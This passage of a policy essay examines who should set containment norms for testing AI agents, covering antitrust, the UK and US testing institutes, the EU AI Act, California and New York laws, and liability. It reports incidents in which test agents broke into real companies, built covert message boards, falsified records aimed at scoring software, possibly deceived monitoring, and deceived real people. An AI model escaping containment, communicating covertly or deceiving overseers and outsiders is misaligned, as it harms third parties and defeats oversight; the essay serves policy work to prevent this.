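Competing companies also have to be careful about what they agree on. In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for pacing development of the most advanced models. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

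The Forum's experience gives Altman some support. Its members have shared safety information for more than a year under legal arrangements designed to comply with existing antitrust law. But legal uncertainty can still discourage cooperation, and Meserole told Congress that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put a question to antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

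An agreement among AI companies on how to test agents should raise much less antitrust concern than an agreement on how fast to develop them. When competitors agree to slow down, they limit what customers can buy, and US courts tend to condemn such agreements without much further inquiry. If they agree to check every sandbox for an internet connection, each can still build what it wants and release it when it wants. Courts usually judge safety standards by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. A careful test may delay a release, but the companies would not be agreeing on the length of the delay.

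Some clauses would look like agreements on pace, such as a minimum number of weeks between testing and release, or a promise that all developers will pause if one model fails a test. Developers could also use a norm to exclude rivals, for example by requiring expensive monitoring for low-risk tests that small companies run. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical safety code. The US Supreme Court denied them immunity from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

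Developers could reduce the risk by drafting the norm in public with smaller companies and independent evaluators, and by tying each requirement to a specific danger. They would also need to keep release dates and commercial plans out of the discussions. The Forum's sharing agreement already provides a related protection by letting members use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

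## Should government testing institutes write them?

Government testing institutes do not sell AI, so they have no product launch to protect when a test goes wrong. They can also compare models from several companies and use secret information. These are good reasons for them to lead in drafting a testing norm. But the British institute has no legal power over developers, and the American one has little money and no permanent head.

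### What an institute can see

The UK's AISI has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States. It tests models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, under agreements with those companies. Anthropic can search its own transcripts for problems but not OpenAI's. An institute that runs both companies' models on the same tasks has a better chance of telling whether a failure comes from one company's training or affects the whole industry.

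Secret information could help evaluators decide how realistic a test should be. If intelligence agencies know which tools criminals give their AI agents, an evaluator can supply those tools and leave out riskier ones that nobody uses. AISI has close links to these agencies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that some of AISI's staff came from British intelligence, including its interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was a senior AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI also shares its findings with Britain's national security bodies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

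A government institute also has reason to count harm to strangers in full, even where a developer would not, and it has a better claim to decide how much risk those strangers should bear. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

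AISI has no power over companies, but it has already changed what they do. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. AISI also spreads its methods through free software. Its *Engineering Playbook* gives other organisations a design for a complete evaluation platform, with links to the code where it is public, and AISI suggests they could use it to build their own AISI. Shared software can spread a norm further than a guidance document can. If the platform blocks internet access by default, a small team gets that protection without reading any guidance.

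### AISI's programme of October 2026

On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister told the United Nations that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI set out its part in this on 12 October. It argued that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. It prioritises new technical practices and controls for these earlier risks.

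The programme therefore covers tests run during development as well as those before release. This matters because OpenAI's agents built their first message board during training, so a check shortly before release would have come too late.

AISI plans to draw on its three years of testing and to work with developers, other governments and technical bodies, including its American counterpart. Together they would establish best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

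Because AISI cannot punish companies, they may describe their failures to it more frankly, and it needs those descriptions to write useful advice. But a developer can help draft a practice and then ignore it. AISI could publish which developers follow each practice. That would put some pressure on the rest, though AISI might lose some goodwill.

Monitoring, for example, is not ready for a formal standard. In a primer of 2 December, AISI defined monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It said that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Some of the most useful ones could also become less effective as AI develops, a danger AISI had described in its *Loss of Oversight* report in May. A standard that required one of today's techniques could keep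 evaluators using it after it had stopped working, whereas advice is easier to revise. A standard could already cover checking a sandbox for an open connection, because that is much more settled.

### The American institute

The US institute began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that CAISI and CAISSI are the same Commerce Department division.

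The new name follows an executive order of September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but CAISSI evaluates existing models.

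CAISSI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That would give AISI, the British institute, roughly $80 million a year. The New York Times reports that the government has backed AISI with £360 million, or about $480 million. This is probably a total for several years, since it equals six years of funding at that rate.

AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, and those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). If CAISSI paid everyone that much, its whole budget would cover about 50 people and leave nothing for computers. A team of that size could write a norm but would struggle to also test every major model.

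### Guidance for training and evaluation

CAISSI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can make up for some of this by working with larger agencies. In October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) run from preparing for an incident to reporting it.

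The guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), it applies especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. It therefore covers tests during development, including the kind OpenAI was running in July.

Several of the practices address failures from the 2026 incidents:

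- Use infrastructure for a single run where possible, and let agents communicate only through intended channels. OpenAI's agents shared a software service and turned it into a message board.
- Limit network access, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. This is looser than Anthropic's default of no internet access.
- Design security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.
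- Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents after an incident. OpenAI's agents had a new message board a day after it restarted its cyber tests in July.

The agencies also ask organisations to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This would have been of limited use to Hugging Face in July, because it did not know whose agents had broken in. A single channel run by a government agency would work better, because a victim could use it without first identifying the culprit.

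After an incident, organisations should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if no outsider is affected. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

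These definitions are wider than one based on harm, and Gemini's intrusions in May would probably count as incidents. OpenAI's first message board would be at least a near-miss, and it appeared two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

The word "uninstructed" could exclude some real incidents, however. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. An evaluator could argue that this was not an incident because the model had been instructed to attack a company of that name. The agencies probably did not intend this reading, since their examples include an agent exploiting a person's mistake in the set-up. A norm that requires reports should still address the point explicitly.

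Governments can also consult more widely than an industry body. In May, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). It now plans to update its general guidelines on cyber incidents, and wants to clarify who is responsible for what among the companies that develop, deploy and use AI, which Anthropic and Irregular had failed to settle between themselves.

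### Government tests before release

The main American testing scheme applies much later in a model's life. It comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, national security officials build a secret benchmark of hacking ability. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold is called a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before they first release the model to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

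On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework for these tests. The tests are voluntary, cover only hacking, and take place before a model reaches the wider public (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use, or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CAISI has a role in the framework.

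The scheme starts only when a company prepares to release a model, so it does not cover a developer's own tests during development. OpenAI never intended to release one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so the scheme would have missed that model.

The government's tests also need containment, because they involve running capable hacking agents. Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on published test tasks, and hostile states could learn from them what the US government fears most. There is much less reason to hide the rules that keep an agent inside its test environment. The practices that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published in October are marked for unrestricted sharing.

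The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has a different complaint about the order. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cyber security. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision.

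The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. No such criteria exist now, so nobody can check whether the government has chosen the partners fairly.

Both proposals would make the scheme more credible, but neither would extend it to tests during development. Outside assessment also takes time, as the Federation acknowledges. A thorough examination can take several weeks, so a 30-day window leaves little time for a second opinion unless the assessors do most of their work on the benchmark, before they receive a particular model.

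### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, could reach further into development. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

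A company's internal controls can cover its training runs and research systems as well as the models it is about to release. If the January standards include test environments, the auditors could check for open connections and shared logins while a model is still in development. If they deal mainly with release decisions, the Accord will have the same gap as the executive order.

Enforcement is uncertain either way. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. CAISSI would be an obvious choice to check the auditors' work, but it would need more staff.

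### A standards body led by the United States?

Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led forum to set standards, according to CEPA. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has supported creating a US standards body. The ideas are similar, but a standards body suggests an organisation whose own staff write the rules, rather than a place where governments and companies negotiate.

Judging by OpenAI's wider position, Altman's forum would probably work alongside a stronger government institute rather than replace it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. It also wants common rules on transparency and accountability for the leading developers, and a government requirement that these developers secure their systems. By August it had urged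 policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

American leadership has practical advantages. Most of the companies involved in the 2026 incidents are American, and so are the agencies with the most influence over them. A single set of standards would also spare developers from meeting different standards in each country, a danger that CEPA raises.

But both men lead companies that the standards would govern. In a forum where developers have most of the technical staff, they could end up writing the standards themselves under a government's name. A body that served the whole public would need its own experts and enough money to keep them. CEPA also quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, as doubting that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. The existing network of government institutes is another option.

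### Can an institute that had an accident write the rules?

AISI's agents tried to deceive real people in July, which counts against having AISI write safety norms. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk, so if it had written a norm in June, it would probably have allowed the set-up that failed in July.

In AISI's defence, it reported the incident promptly and has since learned things about containment that an institute that has never had an accident might not know. But the same could be said of OpenAI, so experience of an accident is not in itself a reason to have a government institute write the norms.

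It would be better for testing institutes to write the norms with a cyber security agency. Testing institutes specialise in measuring what models can do, and they want realistic conditions that bring out a model's full ability. A cyber security agency specialises in keeping intruders out of computer systems, so it would be more likely than a testing institute to object to an open internet connection before a test. AISI drew on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when it strengthened its test environments. The NSA and CISA helped to write the American practices, and a cyber security agency produced Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*.

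### Dependence on the companies

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that this now threatens AISI's way of working, which depends on early access to the most advanced models. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will share a model, disclose an incident, or act when AISI considers a model less safe than the company does.

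AISI also does not receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times. This seriously limits a programme about risks during development. AISI could test OpenAI's finished models repeatedly without learning that agents in training were leaving each other messages.

The handicap matters less when writing norms than when checking whether companies follow them. To write a good rule about shared services, AISI needed to know how OpenAI's agents had misused one, and OpenAI published that in August. Prompt reports of incidents and near-misses would give institutes much of what they need. But if reporting is voluntary, companies will leave out some of their most embarrassing cases, so institutes would learn least about the companies that most needed their advice.

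An institute may also hesitate to propose strict rules because it fears losing access. It can protect itself by writing the rules jointly with other institutes, since a company would find it harder to punish several governments at once.

### An institute that judges itself

AISI runs dangerous tests, so a norm it wrote would apply to its own work. It might avoid rules it would find hard to meet, or interpret its rules leniently after an accident. The Federation of American Scientists has a similar complaint about the NSA, but the NSA would be judging companies' models rather than its own conduct.

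The two jobs are easy enough to separate. AISI could help write the norm while somebody else checks whether its test environments comply. It has already accepted the principle of independent review by asking METR to review its July incident. Routine reviews would cost little compared with the tests and would find some problems before an accident. The reviewer would also need the right to publish, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

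In the United States, CAISSI could write containment rules for the tests under Executive Order 14409, and one of the Federation's proposed research centres could check whether the agencies followed them. Like the agencies, CAISSI should not check its own tests.

### Changes of government

The hardest problem is political. In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. By August the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI models performed, and Congress had begun to ask why.

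CAISSI is also moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that three of the centre's senior officials were due to move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that some critics fear political staff will alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

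Both could be right. Influence would help CAISI get companies to follow its practices, but a norm needs to stay the same even when an accident embarrasses a company the White House favours. Britain's AISI has been steadier, although it too depends on ministers for its budget and priorities.

Publishing norms gives them some protection, because any evaluator can still use the October practices whoever runs CAISSI next year, and other countries can copy them. But somebody has to keep them up to date. AISI's experience with internet access suggests that judgements about risk can quickly become outdated, and an institute that loses its staff or its freedom to publish may leave advice in place long after it stops being safe.

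## Should the law require safe testing?

Government institutes cannot make developers follow their advice on containment. A law could, and it would still apply if an institute lost its director or budget. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. These laws deal mainly with the risks developers must assess and the accidents they must report, and contain very little about how to keep an agent inside its test environment.

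### What Europe requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including any that arise during development, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

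The cybersecurity duty protects the model from theft, but does little to protect outsiders the model might attack. The duty to reduce risks from development is a better basis for requiring containment. But it covers only "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a break-in at one company might not qualify.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. The Code has strict requirements for realistic testing. Evaluators have to bring out at least as much of a model's ability as a criminal could, and test it with tools that match those its users are expected to have. Evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, for most tests, at least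 20 business days.

The Code has no comparable detail on protecting outsiders. It recommends sandboxes, but as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. A developer could meet the Code's standards for a rigorous evaluation while using the same kind of open connection that AISI used in July.

The Code is more useful after an accident. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause.

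Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near-misses, although the Code expects developers to consider them when they reassess their safety frameworks. The AI Office may therefore not learn of a near-miss unless a serious incident follows.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review explains.

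### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The Act may not apply to many of the tests that matter most. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Both exceptions are hard to reconcile with the Code, under which developers should assess risks and track incidents throughout a model's life, including development.

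The two are partly compatible. Once a developer releases a model, the AI Office can ask whether the developer evaluated it properly beforehand. That gives the office some influence over testing, but perhaps none over the testing of a model that never reaches the market, such as the research model in the Hugging Face case.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which stays within the Act. Article 3 defines this as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. That is narrower than the ordinary sense of the words, which seems to include testing an agent with a live internet connection. Breaking into computers is not the intended purpose of a general-purpose model, Anthropic never meant to leave the simulation, and AISI was measuring capability, not compliance.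 A regulator could argue that Article 55 requires capability tests, so running one is a way of checking compliance. Still, the definition suits a trial of exam-marking software in a real school much better than a hacking test.

Article 60 of the Act, on real-world trials of high-risk systems, would have protected the strangers in AISI's test had it applied, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose model on a hacking task. It covers systems for uses such as hiring and policing, and AI in certain regulated products. People who take part in these trials generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. National authorities can also inspect the trials unannounced.

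### Was Anthropic's worst case a "serious incident"?

Anthropic considers its most serious incident by impact to be the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Whether Anthropic had to report them under the Act depends on several questions.

One question is whether the Act applied at all. It has an exclusion for testing before release, so Anthropic could argue that a run fell outside the Act if that version of the model was not yet on the EU market that day. If the version was already on the market, the exclusion would not apply.

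The event must also be an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". A model with tools is a system, but the Act does not define "incident". In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Nobody planned an attack on a real company, so this condition is probably met, although Anthropic could reply that the model did what its prompt asked. The guidance is only suggestive here because, as the law firm Freshfields notes, it concerns a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems and does not address Article 55.

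Causation is easier to establish, because the definition covers events that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", which is broad enough to include an attack made possible by a contractor's mistake.

The hardest question is whether the harm was of a kind that must be reported. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The model did get into a company database. If the database held personal data about people in the EU, the access may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Anthropic has not said whose data it was. Even if there was an infringement, the draft guidance would make only large-scale interference with such rights reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Stolen credentials are expensive to replace, but that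 expense is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

On the public facts, the case probably does not meet the Act's own definition. It fits the Code much better, because the Code's five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But under the Code, the Act's definitions override its own, and the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. If the five-day deadline did apply, Anthropic had until 29 July, five days after it identified the incidents and one day before it published them.

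Another difficulty is that Article 55 binds companies that provide models, and AISI only tests models. So only Anthropic and OpenAI could have owed the AI Office a report about AISI's incident.

### What the AI Office has been told

OpenAI has filed at least one formal incident report, about the German-language wiki its agents took over, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article of the Act it came under. Hennis doubts that the Act required the report, since the wiki was dormant and nobody was hurt.

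OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public. This is weaker evidence, and an informal warning is not the same as a formal report. Anthropic does not appear to have announced one.

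OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, named after RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Yet OpenAI did file a report about an incident involving a wiki, which may not have needed one. Companies are evidently deciding for themselves what counts as serious.

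In October the EU AI Office sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The dispute could produce the first authoritative answer on how the Act treats tests before release.

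### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, one after unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other after a loss of control over the model. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 test incidents caused harm close to these levels.

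The fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion is sensible, because a developer that tested for deception would otherwise have to report its successful tests. But it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its July test to elicit hacking. If the agents deceived OpenAI's monitoring during that test, the exclusion would probably not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the falsified records were small experiments aimed at scoring software and did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.

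Mythos 5's campaign against the open-source maintainer would not count under this heading, however elaborate the deception, because the maintainer was not the developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed would have counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That definition would have fit the 2026 incidents fairly well, but amendments in 2026 replaced it with one largely copied from California's.

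| | Deadline for reporting | Treatment of evaluations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Tests before release may fall outside the Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Excludes deception that the test was designed to elicit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Largely as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

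A different provision of California's law comes closest to regulating the tests themselves. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments. A state official could use these summaries to ask about test environments, but the law sets no standard for those environments. Neither state's law puts duties on a contractor such as Irregular unless the contractor develops such models itself.

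### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing their most advanced systems, or pay at least $1 million a day. The government would no longer depend on voluntary access, but it would run dangerous tests much more often, so the department would need strict containment rules of its own.

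Anthropic has been circulating a different proposal, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress.

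If evaluators needed a licence, the government could require them to show that they can contain an agent before they receive a model without safeguards. Anthropic's draft does not require a licence, so it would leave that check to contracts such as Anthropic's own. But a slow or expensive licence would favour big contractors over small non-profits.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. If the final version overrode the reporting rules in California and New York without replacing them, the United States would have no legal duties covering AI incidents of this kind. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

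### Who pays when an agent harms an outsider?

Computer-misuse law fits these accidents badly because it generally requires a guilty mind. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, hacking is a crime only if the person intends to access a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, likewise punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Anthropic and Irregular thought their agents were in a simulation. AISI knew its agents were online but did not intend them to attack anyone. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real, but courts cannot convict a model.

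Prosecutors would have a better case against an evaluator who learned that an agent was inside a stranger's network and let it continue. The American statute also lets victims sue, but not for negligently designed software, so careless evaluators face little legal risk under it.

That leaves the ordinary law of negligence, under which a victim has to show that the evaluator owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused damage. OpenAI is probably the developer most exposed on the second point, because it had warnings in June and early July and resumed its tests. In the Irregular cases, both companies may be at fault, since neither checked the connection. Their contract can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away a third party's right to sue either company.

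The type of damage may be a bigger obstacle, because courts in Britain and many American states are reluctant to award compensation in negligence for financial losses that don't result from injury or physical damage, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. A victim could argue that running a hacking agent without safeguards is so dangerous that the evaluator should pay even if it took care, as companies that use explosives often must, but courts have seldom extended that rule to software.

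The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products released after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They mainly compensate individuals, though, and a developer has a defence if it never put the product on the market.

Whether a victim can sue a government evaluator depends on where the victim is. Britain has allowed negligence claims against the Crown since 1947, and AISI is part of a government department. But an American maintainer who sued in the United States could fail. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out a claim by a man in Maryland whose computer Ethiopia had allegedly infected with spyware, because part of the wrongdoing took place abroad.

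American agencies have a different protection, which is that people cannot sue them over decisions that involve policy judgement. Those decisions might include opening an internet connection to make a test more realistic. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that this protection does not apply when an official breaks a specific mandatory rule. A binding rule on internet access would therefore give victims a stronger claim, while voluntary guidance probably would not.

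Evidence is a problem whoever the defendant is. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that the organisation that caused an incident may hold the main record of it, and may not look at that record until something prompts it to. Some of the companies that Claude attacked had not noticed the intrusion, so they could not have sued until Anthropic told them.

### The case for legal duties

A legal duty would put all developers under the same obligation, so careful ones would be at less of a competitive disadvantage. It would also bind companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, and stay in force when a company rewrote its own policy.

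The law can also make a developer take harm to strangers into account. In the earlier example, a $1 million precaution prevents $3 million in expected losses, of which only $500,000 falls on the developer. If the developer expected to pay a share *s* of the other $2.5 million in damages, the precaution would save it $500,000 + *s* × $2.5 million, which exceeds the $1 million cost once *s* is above 20%. Liability can therefore make the precaution worthwhile for the developer even if many victims never recover their losses, but not if most never learn that the developer harmed them.

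The strongest argument for requiring safe testing by law is that outsiders have not consented to the risk. Companies that buy an AI model accept some risk in exchange for its benefits, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to any. Legislators can limit that risk on outsiders' behalf.

### The case against

Rules on AI go out of date quickly. The Code was less than a year old when OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes, and its advice on sandboxes was already too narrow. California's thresholds were designed for catastrophes and would exclude nearly everything that went wrong in 2026. A legislator writing today might instead write detailed rules about package registries and capture-the-flag prompts that would be useless by 2028.

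Duties could also deter testing. A non-profit that risks a lawsuit over every accident may stop testing hacking agents. This is more of a worry for independent evaluators, who can give up the work, than for large developers in Europe, whom Article 55 obliges to evaluate their models anyway.

Anthropic searched its old transcripts without being ordered to, but a company that expected a fine for whatever it found might search less thoroughly. Although the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, that does not stop a regulator from using the facts in it. Lawmakers could encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for companies that search and report promptly, and by reserving the heaviest fines for concealment.

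Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, is wary of legislating in a hurry after each new incident. He told Scientific American that better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the immediate failures in testing. He thinks accountability for agents in general use is the larger question, because people create these agents and give them their tasks.

Martin is right that legislators should not write technical rules in response to the latest accident. But clearer liability, the remedy he prefers, would itself take legislation or years of court cases, and it depends on victims learning what happened. A short law could require evaluators to notify anyone whose systems an agent enters without permission and to keep the transcripts. Neither duty depends on today's technology, and both would make liability work better.

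### Lessons from laboratories

Biologists have long worked under graded safety rules. At biosafety level 1, they handle harmless microbes with little more than lab coats and hand-washing. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits. An EU directive on genetically modified microbes makes a similar scale legally binding. Laboratories need the regulator's consent before starting work in the two most dangerous classes, while low-risk work requires far less paperwork. With a scale like this for AI agents, a small team testing a shopping assistant would not have to take the precautions needed for a hacking agent.

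The directive also has a better trigger for reporting than the AI laws do. Laboratories must immediately report any significant unintended release that could endanger people or the environment, even if nobody falls ill. A similar rule for AI would have evaluators report that an agent had escaped, without first having to decide whether the harm was serious.

Britain's experience shows why someone other than a laboratory's funder should enforce such rules. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, probably through leaky drains. An institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and disagreement over who should pay had delayed repairs. The ministry that licensed the work also funded the institute. An official review recommended making the independent Health and Safety Executive the regulator instead.

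The comparison fails in an important respect, because biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they choose a laboratory for it, whereas evaluators test a new model partly to find out how dangerous it is. The model's predecessor is a poor guide, as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations showed. Unlike a microbe, a model can also study its containment and leave instructions for later models.

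A scale for agents should therefore depend mostly on what the evaluator knows beforehand, such as whether the safeguards are off, whether the task involves attacking something, and what the agent could reach if the sandbox failed. A new model would start at the strictest level for its type of test, and the evaluator would need evidence to move it to a less strict one.

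## Can independent evaluators and standards bodies do it?

When a law requires safe testing, someone still has to write rules for what counts as adequate containment, precise enough that two engineers would reach the same verdict on the same sandbox. Someone also has to inspect the sandbox. Standards bodies have long experience writing such rules, and independent evaluators are learning to check what AI companies do. But most of what both groups have published on AI is about whether a test gives a trustworthy result, with little about the people a test might hurt.

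### What evaluators ask of developers

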